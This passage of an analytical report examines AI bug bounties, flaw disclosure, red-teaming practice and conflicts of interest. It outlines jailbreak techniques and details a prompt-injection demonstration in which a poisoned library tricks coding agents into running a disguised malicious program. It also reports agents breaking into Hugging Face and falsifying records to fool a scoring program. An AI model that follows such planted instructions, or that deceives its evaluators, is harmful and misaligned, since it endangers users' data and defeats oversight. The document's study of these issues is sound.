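Companies also narrow their rules when they cannot keep up with reports. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about product flaws through its open-source bounty, which is separate from its AI programme. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the pause to a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. A change in scope is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed its mind about which flaws are dangerous.

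### Paying for jailbreaks

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that might not qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Among other things, it covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, as long as the reporter can show plausible and material harm. OpenAI does not say that an attacker must cause the action, so a report about an agent that deleted files on its own initiative could qualify. This makes the program the closest of OpenAI's bounties to paying for reports of misaligned behaviour.

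OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injections only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would be useful to a criminal. If a malicious email hijacks an assistant one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it to 50 people has a 99.5 percent chance of hijacking at least one assistant.

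OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty but pays for some of them in a private biology programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the award to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge it has set in advance. OpenAI chooses the participants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders may never learn how many succeed.

Anthropic has run similar programmes. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one in which the company invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safety classifiers it had not yet deployed. These classifiers are a separate layer of protection against jailbreaks.

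These programmes show that a bounty can cover jailbreaks if the company defines the target narrowly enough. A fixed challenge leaves the researcher and the company less room to argue afterwards about whether a reply was harmful. They also agree beforehand that the harm is serious.

A company can block a particular jailbreak without fixing the model's general weakness. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. OpenAI's argument that such problems cannot be fixed directly may be true of the model, but it is less convincing for the system around it.

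The maximum awards differ widely. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the OpenAI security figure, and Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the Safety Bug Bounty figure.

| Programme | What can earn the top award | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | An exceptional critical security flaw | $172,000 with bonuses |
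| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | An attack that changes a victim's account or data | $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | A severe, consistently reproducible safety problem | $7,500 |

Only one of these programmes might pay for reports of an agent's unprompted misbehaviour, and its maximum payout is the lowest, at about 4% of the highest. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a critical flaw in ChatGPT could expose a large number of users at once. But a researcher who lives on bounties has little financial reason to spend a month watching agents for misaligned behaviour.

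### Anthropic's public policy

Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days but sets no deadline for replying to messages about model safety. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that jailbreaks described in July still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails about its mistakes. One person's account is weak evidence of how Anthropic usually treats such reports.

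Several of the policy's smaller rules affect how many flaws Anthropic recognises. The company is working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. The researcher RyotaK might therefore count about 50 flaws that Anthropic would count as one.

Anthropic also treats flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated jobs that run on GitHub, as "non-core" unless they affect a core product. Some of the most serious attacks that Microsoft and Novee reported began in GitHub Actions. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a change in its documentation.

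In the policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it gives them written permission. The policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, although it also refers to HackerOne's general guidelines. By contrast, Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in open-source software gives the maintainers a fixed number of days. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting a similar flaw to another company, which matters when several companies' models share a weakness.

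### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

Even when a company accepts a flaw, the flaw may not get a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that in most cases CVEs should go to applications and to frameworks, the software that loads and runs models, rather than to the models themselves.

Under the CVE rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA says that most CVEs proposed for models actually concern faults in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems such as tampering with a model file before a customer downloads it, or the model's statistical behaviour. It regards this behaviour, such as memorising training data or being manipulated by adversarial prompts, as inherent in models.

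NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection attack, someone sends an application carefully written queries to extract the contents of its database one bit at a time. The database answers each query as designed. The fault lies in the application, which passed a stranger's text to the database without checking it. In NVIDIA's view, an application that gives strangers unrestricted access to a model has the same flaw.

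Before anyone assigns a CVE to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning its training data. The compromised model is a particular file, and a CVE might help people identify and avoid it, although NVIDIA often prefers to handle such cases by checking where data and models come from.

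The argument is convincing for many faults. If malicious code runs when an application opens a model file, switching to a safer file format removes the danger, so the CVE number belongs to the software that opened the file. The CVE Program's working group also thinks most issues arise in applications.

The database comparison is weaker for repairs. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately to the database, which keeps them apart. A language model has no equally reliable safeguard, so the programmer can only limit the damage.

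The answer to NVIDIA's question about the intended function also depends on who defines that function. A model that reveals a secret it was supposed to protect has failed if its function is to do what the developer trained it for. But if its function is just to turn inputs into outputs according to its training, it can hardly ever fail, however harmful the result.

NVIDIA is right that a CVE for "this model can be jailbroken" would be useless. But some weaknesses are specific enough that a customer would want to know about them. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed in how vulnerable they were in Anthropic's browser tests, and the jailbreak that led to the export controls on Fable 5 had its own fix.

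A weakness in a model is hard to track across products without a shared number. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can reach Claude through Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside products such as Cursor. If a researcher found a sentence that made one version of a model ignore limits on its tools, NVIDIA's approach would require a separate CVE for each vulnerable application, and somebody would have to test each application first. A company whose product used the same model would have no number to search for and no simple way to check whether a later version had fixed the problem.

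A CVE identifier may still be a poor fit for flaws in AI models. Developers can change a hosted model without customers installing anything, and a misaligned tendency may become rarer without disappearing, so no version would count as patched. A record for models could instead list the affected versions, the test conditions and how often the problem occurred.

### One report for several companies

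Several outside researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. The answer was often to fill in a different form for each recipient.

In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith testers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that puts part of that proposal into practice.

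To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had seven fields, while the form from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. The people who receive reports wanted plenty of detail, but those who write them wanted a short form.

Reporters using FLARE-AI first classify the flaw, then see only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a standard report that other software can read, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess or send. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave such guidance.

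FLARE-AI accepts a much wider range of problems than the bounties. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow violations of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have caused harm yet. Someone who sees an agent exceed its instructions can therefore report it as a flaw without presenting it as a security breach.

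OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, but a developer that receives a report can still apply its own rules and do nothing, as OpenAI did with NVIDIA's Codex report. FLARE-AI does not publish reports itself, although some of the databases that can receive them do. Wider distribution is also risky, because more people will know the details of an attack before anyone has stopped it.

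### Reporting duties under state law

Some governments now require companies to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, starting on January 1, 2027.

New York's deadline is about a fifth as long as California's, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths and injuries that result from a stolen model or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law therefore covers some misaligned behaviour even when nobody has been hurt.

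Most of the flaws that red teams publish would fall far below that threshold. A stolen access key or a successful jailbreak would not normally count. Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not count, because it injured nobody and the falsified records that investigators examined were meant to fool a scoring program, not OpenAI's staff.

A deadline also has little effect until someone at the company realises there is something to report, and OpenAI was slow to realise this in the Hugging Face case.

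## Interviews with red teamers and outside reviews of their work

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and identified them only by number. Some described their managers in terms that companies would not publish on their blogs.

Eight of the 17 interviewees worked for technology companies, two for contractors that test other firms' systems, five as university researchers and two on government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers only interviewed people who had handled harmful AI-generated content, so the interviews are mostly about safeguard failures and can't establish whether Chinese companies also look for misaligned behaviour.

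### How employers set the scope

The contractors saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers and looked for security flaws. People inside technology companies described a broader job that included judging how a system and its users respond, but some of them worked within tight limits. One was on a four-person team at a social media platform whose AI writes comments under users' posts. Each member was responsible for a different set of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous advice in words that aren't on the list.

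University researchers had more freedom than company staff to choose which risks to study. Two of them said researchers often report their findings directly to regulators, which company staff generally avoided.

Few interviewees had studied the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were protecting, the answers included teenagers, people who are easily misled, and only the customers of one shopping platform. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

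### Late tests and junior testers

Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix. One contractor's team tested weather-forecasting software and was able to create false disaster warnings and pause the sensors that supplied the AI. The project's leaders at first thought the false warnings might make good publicity. When they realized that the defenders, or "blue team", could not fix the underlying flaw, they angrily ordered the red team to stop. The other contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win.

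Red teamers were often in a poor position to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Working closely with the developers also narrowed the attacks some red teamers tried. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it where those colleagues expect. Another recalled a manager telling the team to skip any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it, which would leave that assumption untested.

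Many interviewees wrote up their findings and also proposed fixes, so the work of red and blue teams overlapped. Findings that fit the existing design seem to have had a reasonable chance of leading to a fix, but those that cast doubt on the design met resistance. Some employers wanted only to avoid a regulator's attention. An engineer at a shopping company said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant firm in AI safety.

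Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. The lists of sensitive terms probably reflect Chinese rules on online content and may have no close equivalent at Microsoft or NVIDIA. Pressure from a launch date is less likely to be specific to China. It may be one reason the company accounts covered earlier almost never mention a red team stopping a launch, although no interviewee is known to have worked for those companies.

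### The volunteers of 2022

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) describe a much freer kind of work in *Summon a demon and bind it*. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks. Participants included researchers and engineers, an artist, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Derczynski works at NVIDIA.

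The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds a description of an activity from interviews rather than testing a hypothesis. They concluded that red teaming a language model means looking for its limits by hand, without malice, and as part of a community that shares its discoveries. They also found an "alchemist mindset", in which people mixed techniques without knowing why some of them worked. Only four participants called what they did red teaming, while six called it prompt engineering. The researchers chose the label "red teaming" afterwards.

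The study catalogues 35 techniques. Some participants encoded a forbidden request to get it past a filter, or asked for the answer as a poem. One first asked how to collect more paper clips, then raised the number until the model explained how to turn all matter on Earth into paper clips. Another participant mentioned people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic", an early and careless version of an attack success rate.

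NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* summarises the study and says that red teaming is "never malicious". The interviews only weakly support "never", because Inie and colleagues took participants at their word, acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess to a crime, and treated the absence of malice as part of the definition of red teaming. "Manual" is also partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers chose to study people who write their own prompts. It is now a poor description of the field, since OpenAI's automated attacker has far outperformed human testers.

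Participants in the 2022 study mostly chose their own targets, often out of curiosity or for fun, and had no blue team they might deliberately lose to. The Chinese interviewees worked with managers, keyword lists and release dates. Much of the contrast probably comes from this difference in employment, so the 2022 findings about playful exploration should not be applied to corporate teams without evidence from those teams.

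NVIDIA has one red team for language models and another for AI systems generally. It says it postpones releasing models that fall short of expectations, but it doesn't name any that it has postponed.

NVIDIA divides the work into security red teaming, which covers attacks on things like confidentiality, and content red teaming, which covers unwanted behaviour "under adversarial manipulation". Its overall definition includes any behaviour that poses a risk to the systems using a model, so it doesn't exclude cases where a model oversteps its instructions when nobody is manipulating it. But such cases fit neither branch well, and it isn't obvious who would be responsible for them.

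### Two meanings of "system"

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the wider system. Microsoft's red team, however, mostly tests whole systems. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "system" has a different meaning in each. For Microsoft, a system is a model together with its software, data and permissions. Majumdar and colleagues also include the people who use the product, the organisation that built it and the decision to build it. They count testing a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT as part of the narrow approach they criticise.

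They propose red teaming at seven stages, from a product's inception to its retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might be worse off if the product worked as planned. During design, it would ask how people might rely on the product too much and what would happen if the system operated outside its intended conditions. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the product's field would take part alongside engineers.

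Microsoft's record is good evidence against the charge that companies test only models, though only in Microsoft's case. It does less to rebut the complaint about timing, because the team's published cases concern things that somebody had already built. The Chinese interviews also support that complaint. However, Majumdar and colleagues rely on argument and earlier literature and did not survey companies' practices. A firm's legal or policy staff may ask the early questions without calling it red teaming.

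A wider view might also have helped with misaligned behaviour. In the 2026 hacking tests, models attacked real organisations. Someone reviewing the design of those tests could have asked what a model would do if it could neither finish its task nor give up, a question that testing the model in isolation would not have raised.

The choice of test prompts can narrow the work in the same way. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts that many automated tests use. Some started from scratch, some adapted existing collections, and others drew on people's conversations with models. Depending on their training, they treated the work as exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers concluded that the way these people think about risk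 leads them to overlook who the user is, the setting and the kind of exchange. A list of single English prompts will miss harms that develop only over several turns or in another language.

### The "security theater" charge

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues suggested that AI red teaming might be "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. According to Ren and colleagues, Feffer's group objected that the field had no clear guidelines or reporting standards. They wanted organisations to define the goal of each exercise, base it on realistic threats and decide how to report and act on the findings.

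Later evidence partly supports the charge that red teaming is done for show. The charge is fair when a boss wants the defenders to win and, to a lesser degree, when a company tests only for words on a regulator's list. But it is wrong where red teaming has plainly changed products, as with OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's browser safeguards. For most products, nobody outside the company can tell whether the charge is true, because companies publish so little about what they fix.

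### Scores for safety frameworks

Outsiders could check companies against written commitments. Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

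Two of the criteria concern open-ended red teaming, a search for dangers that nobody has yet listed. One covers work by the company's own staff and the other work by third parties. To score high on the second, a company must commit to a third-party search before release and explain why the testers have enough time, access and expertise. A score of 10 percent means the framework barely addresses the subject.

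| Company | Overall score | Open-ended red teaming by staff | Open-ended red teaming by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
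| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The reviewers scored only the companies' written frameworks, so a zero does not show that a company lacks the practice. Anthropic got no credit for the account of open-ended red teaming it published in 2022, and OpenAI scored zero even though it lets outside experts add to its list of things to test. Scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. The reviewers also checked only whether a commitment was present and did not judge the quality of the process behind it.

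Third-party red teaming has very little effect on the overall scores because the reviewers gave it a weight of only 1.5 percent. The low totals have many other causes. For example, no company promised not to interfere with evaluation findings, and the median score was 6 percent for "assurance processes", meant to provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm. That criterion is more closely related to misaligned behaviour than most of the others.

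A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that better frameworks are feasible now. Their argument is fair about what companies are willing to put in writing, but a commitment that suits one company may not suit another.

The rankings depend a good deal on what the reviewers chose to count. The reviewers put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. They disclose that SaferAI, where they all worked on the study, had helped G42 write the framework they ranked third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

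The lack of a commitment to look for unfamiliar dangers still matters. Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, had not covered the conditions in which its models later caused serious harm. An open-ended search might also have missed those conditions, but a test plan limited to known risks had little chance of finding them.

### Time and access for outside testers

The access a company grants limits how far outside testers can search. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, so that companies, testers and regulators can say exactly what a tester received.

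| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as how likely the model considered each next word, and train it further on their own data | Details such as how the company ran its own tests and how well its filters work |
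| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and red-teaming transcripts |

With the lowest level of access, testers have to guess why a model failed. If it doesn't answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing. Testers can tell the two apart more easily if they also get a version without safety training, which a company can provide even at this level. But they can't try every possible prompt. Deeper access lets them look for abilities or misaligned behaviour that never appeared in the replies they collected.

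Short testing periods also limit what outside testers can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test to follow up on an unexpected result or repeat a test that broke.

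Companies have reasons not to give testers deeper access. Testers could leak trade secrets or work out parts of a model's design, and supervising them takes staff time. A model may also change so much during 20 days of testing that the results no longer apply to the version the company releases. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts with only the permissions they need. Other industries already use such measures with auditors. The proposal doesn't measure how many more faults testers would find at each level of access, so its case for the higher levels is based mainly on what testers could do with the extra tools.

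The access levels are designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, and tests for misaligned behaviour may call for different priorities. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face learned most from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Under this scheme, a tester might get a model's reasoning at the first level but would see the company's own red-teaming transcripts only at the third. It may make sense to share those transcripts earlier in tests for misaligned behaviour, even with testers who never see the model's internal workings.

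## Conflicts of interest and the checks on them

Outside testers who get deep access to a company's models usually give the company some control over what they publish. The company's own red team has even less freedom, because it needs its employer's permission to publish anything. A team that tests a rival's product, by contrast, gains if the rival looks careless. A security firm may sell the fix for a flaw it reports, and a developer may advertise its model by publicizing the flaws the model finds in other people's software.

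Knowing about these interests is not enough to tell whether they changed a published account, but several documented cases offer some evidence.

### Permission to publish

Someone has to read both a company's public account and its internal one to learn whether the public one is softer. METR, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, read both versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

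*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

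The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader might easily have imagined 1.5 and would not have learned how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

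This case concerns a risk report, so it is only indirect evidence about red teams, but it shows how a company can leave a milder impression than its own figures support without writing anything false. Nobody outside Anthropic would have noticed this if METR had not read the private version.

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic described its models' four intrusions at length and later withdrew its milder explanation of them. However, it had already contacted the organisations it could reach, so the intrusions might have become public anyway. A serious fault that nobody outside the company knows about is easier to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell how often companies do this.

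### Testing a rival

Brave tested Perplexity's browser while developing a competing assistant, but Perplexity confirmed the flaw Brave reported. Amazon's part in the export controls on Anthropic's models is harder to interpret.

In June 2026, the US government imposed the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic shut off access to both models. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reports that Amazon had alerted the government. Amazon could benefit from Anthropic's trouble because it sells competing AI models, but it could also lose money because it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Its financial interests therefore do not reveal its motive, and it may simply have thought the jailbreak was dangerous.

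Anthropic built a classifier to block the jailbreak, which is good evidence that the jailbreak worked. Whether it justified export controls depends on how much the jailbroken model could add to what an attacker could already do, and Anthropic's fix does not establish that.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results at the same time. This reduced the problem of rivalry because each company knew that an unfair test might prompt one in return. The same arrangement could also make both companies more lenient than an outside tester would be.

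### Selling the remedy

NVIDIA ends its report on OpenAI's Codex by recommending dedicated security agents to check the work of coding agents, pinning outside libraries to exact versions, limiting which files an agent can change, and setting up alerts for unexpected changes. It also recommends two of its own products, the scanner garak and the filtering tool NeMo Guardrails.

Most of this advice requires no NVIDIA product, and for protecting configuration files the company names Santa, a third-party tool. Protecting those files also addresses the attack most directly, because the malicious library worked by overwriting one. NVIDIA reports no test of whether garak would have detected the weakness or whether NeMo Guardrails would have stopped the attack, so the recommendation to use them may be sound, but the Codex experiment doesn't support it.

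Mindgard says openly that its disclosures feed a "proprietary knowledge base" and strengthen the security platform it sells. Vendors have accepted most of its reports, which suggests that most of the flaws are real. But Mindgard does not say how many of them its platform found without help from its researchers, so customers cannot use the number of flaws to estimate what the platform would find in their own products.

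A firm that advertises a running total of the vulnerabilities it has found also has a reason to prefer many small findings to one that takes months. Conventional flaws are a good way to raise the total because a vendor can confirm them quickly. A study of how an agent behaves when nobody attacks it might find no vulnerabilities to add.

### Advertising a model by the flaws it finds

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it emphasised the model's skill at finding software flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the announcement "a marketing post". She wanted to know how many of the findings were false alarms, how the model compared with existing tools, and how much work people had done by hand.

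The security writer Bruce Schneier also criticizes the project in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He calls it a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He welcomes the project's discovery of flaws, but is suspicious of how few patches there have been and objects that Anthropic is asking people to trust it without providing the details.

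Some evidence suggests that other models can do similar work. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a post on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, describes an outside check in which eight existing open models found the same flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had found. This counts against any claim that only Mythos could have found it. It is weaker evidence about searches from scratch, because anyone who repeats a search already knows there is something to find. The check also did not cover writing working exploits, where Anthropic reported its largest improvement over the previous model.

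Anthropic has since answered some of Khlaaf's questions. Its dashboard gives the share of reviewed findings that were valid and the number of reports that went out without outside review, but no comparison with existing tools. Critics can now use these figures against the company. The blogger Davi Ottenheimer points out that, in the May figures, people had checked only 28 percent of the findings Claude rated high or critical, though he acknowledges that Anthropic's update makes this clear.

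The AI Now Institute argues in its *Exploit Brief* that AI companies exaggerate the danger from attackers who use AI, then sell AI as the necessary defence. Governments and companies may adopt these tools quickly without considering that the tools can themselves be attacked.

To support the last point, the institute attacked Claude Code and Codex while they were doing defensive work. It added three files and a few lines of documentation to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations. The new lines recommended running a script called security.sh before submitting changes. The script appeared to run ordinary security checks, but it also launched a malicious program.

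The institute expected Claude Code to inspect the malicious program, so it added the source code of a harmless program with almost the same name. It then copied text from the harmless code into the malicious program, so that the malicious program looked like the compiled version of that code, and told the agent to perform security testing on the library. Claude Code ran in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands it considers safe, and it launched the malicious program without asking the user. The same files worked unchanged against Codex. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

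The demonstration shows that a malicious library can take over an agent asked to check it. That is a serious risk for anyone who runs such an agent on a computer with access to important data. The institute says it repeated the attack successfully "numerous times" but does not give a success rate.

The broader argument is less convincing. The institute calls AI's offensive abilities unsubstantiated, which is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR has removed finding new exploits from a list of things AI would probably learn to do, because AI can now do it. The institute also concludes that nobody can fix these flaws in the model itself, but an attack on four models cannot establish that.

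The attack also does not show that Anthropic's searches of open-source code do more harm than good. In the searches it described in April, Anthropic ran the target in a container with no internet connection. The institute replies that sandboxes have flaws too and cites two in Claude Code's sandbox, but its demonstration did not include a sandbox escape.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that the work gets real flaws repaired and that publishing details before a patch would help attackers. Its disclosure policy also limits how much it can inflate the results. Anthropic will generally defer to a maintainer who disagrees about how serious a flaw is, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using it. It promises to label AI-produced reports and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of them. If a maintainer does not answer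 within 15 days, it aims to involve an outside coordinator.

The critics and Anthropic can both be right about much of this. Repairing Firefox makes its users safer even if it also helps Anthropic sell Claude. Anthropic's commercial interest gives readers more reason to doubt claims that Claude is uniquely capable, and to ask for comparisons with other models and tools, than to doubt that the individual flaws exist.

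### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Companies that release models also help write the definitions by which others judge those models. NVIDIA, for example, argues that faults in models should almost never receive CVEs. That rule would leave NVIDIA's own models with almost no CVEs on record, but it would also work against the company's interests by directing more CVEs to the frameworks that run models, which NVIDIA makes too. Six of the 15 unpublished flaws at the top of Mindgard's list are in TensorRT and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running models.

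Definitions can also determine who has to respond to a report. The AI Now Institute says its attack falls outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. It told both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack, but it reports no answer from either. If neither company accepts such reports, the attack will not appear in their counts of accepted vulnerabilities, even though anyone can run it.

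### What an outsider can check

A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim wrong. NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models depends on whether a model resembles a database, and that doesn't change with who makes the comparison. Rejecting every interested source would leave very little evidence, since most people who can test these systems work for someone with a stake in the result. Even the AI Now Institute, which sells no security products, campaigns on AI policy and uses its attack to argue against rapid deployment.

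It is more useful to separate the claims that outsiders can check from those they have to take on trust.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents will run a disguised program during a security review (AI Now) | Run the published files | How often the attack works, and whether it works on later versions |
| Vendors accepted 132 flaws (Mindgard) | Ask the vendors or look for their advisories | How serious the flaws are, and what happened to the other 24 reports |
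| HAWK is weaker than its designers intended (Anthropic) | Run the published attack on a smaller version | How much the supervising researcher contributed |
| Most reviewed flaws in open-source software are real (Anthropic) | Wait for publication, then reproduce them | The quality of findings nobody has reviewed |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (METR) | Examine the evidence METR could publish | What the redacted evidence shows |

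Reproducible demonstrations require the least trust in the tester's honesty, but they can go out of date quickly. The AI Now Institute lists the versions it attacked and warns that Anthropic or OpenAI may change the software behind them. A failed attempt to reproduce the attack six months later would not prove the original result false. Demonstrations can also help attackers, so the institute replaced the malicious program in its public files with a harmless one and offers the original to AI companies and researchers on request.

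A vendor's confirmation of a flaw is strong evidence because the vendor would usually prefer the flaw not to exist. A vendor's refusal to confirm a flaw is much weaker evidence that there is none. Similarly, a finder's concession is more believable when it means giving up some credit for the discovery, as NVIDIA did when it accepted OpenAI's reasoning about Codex.

Anthropic pays the security firms that review Claude's findings. A firm that wants more work has some reason to avoid disappointing Anthropic, but maintainers eventually receive the reports and can reject them. The maintainer of curl often rejected reports publicly, though the firms had apparently not reviewed those reports. A volunteer maintainer with hundreds of unread reports may also be tempted to rate a flaw as minor, and accepting the maintainer's judgement does not remove that bias.

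Anthropic's ledger of hashes prevents the company from quietly rewriting a finding, but readers can't use it to check whether the finding was right or what the company left out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Independent evaluators can examine material that a company does not publish. In 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

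METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

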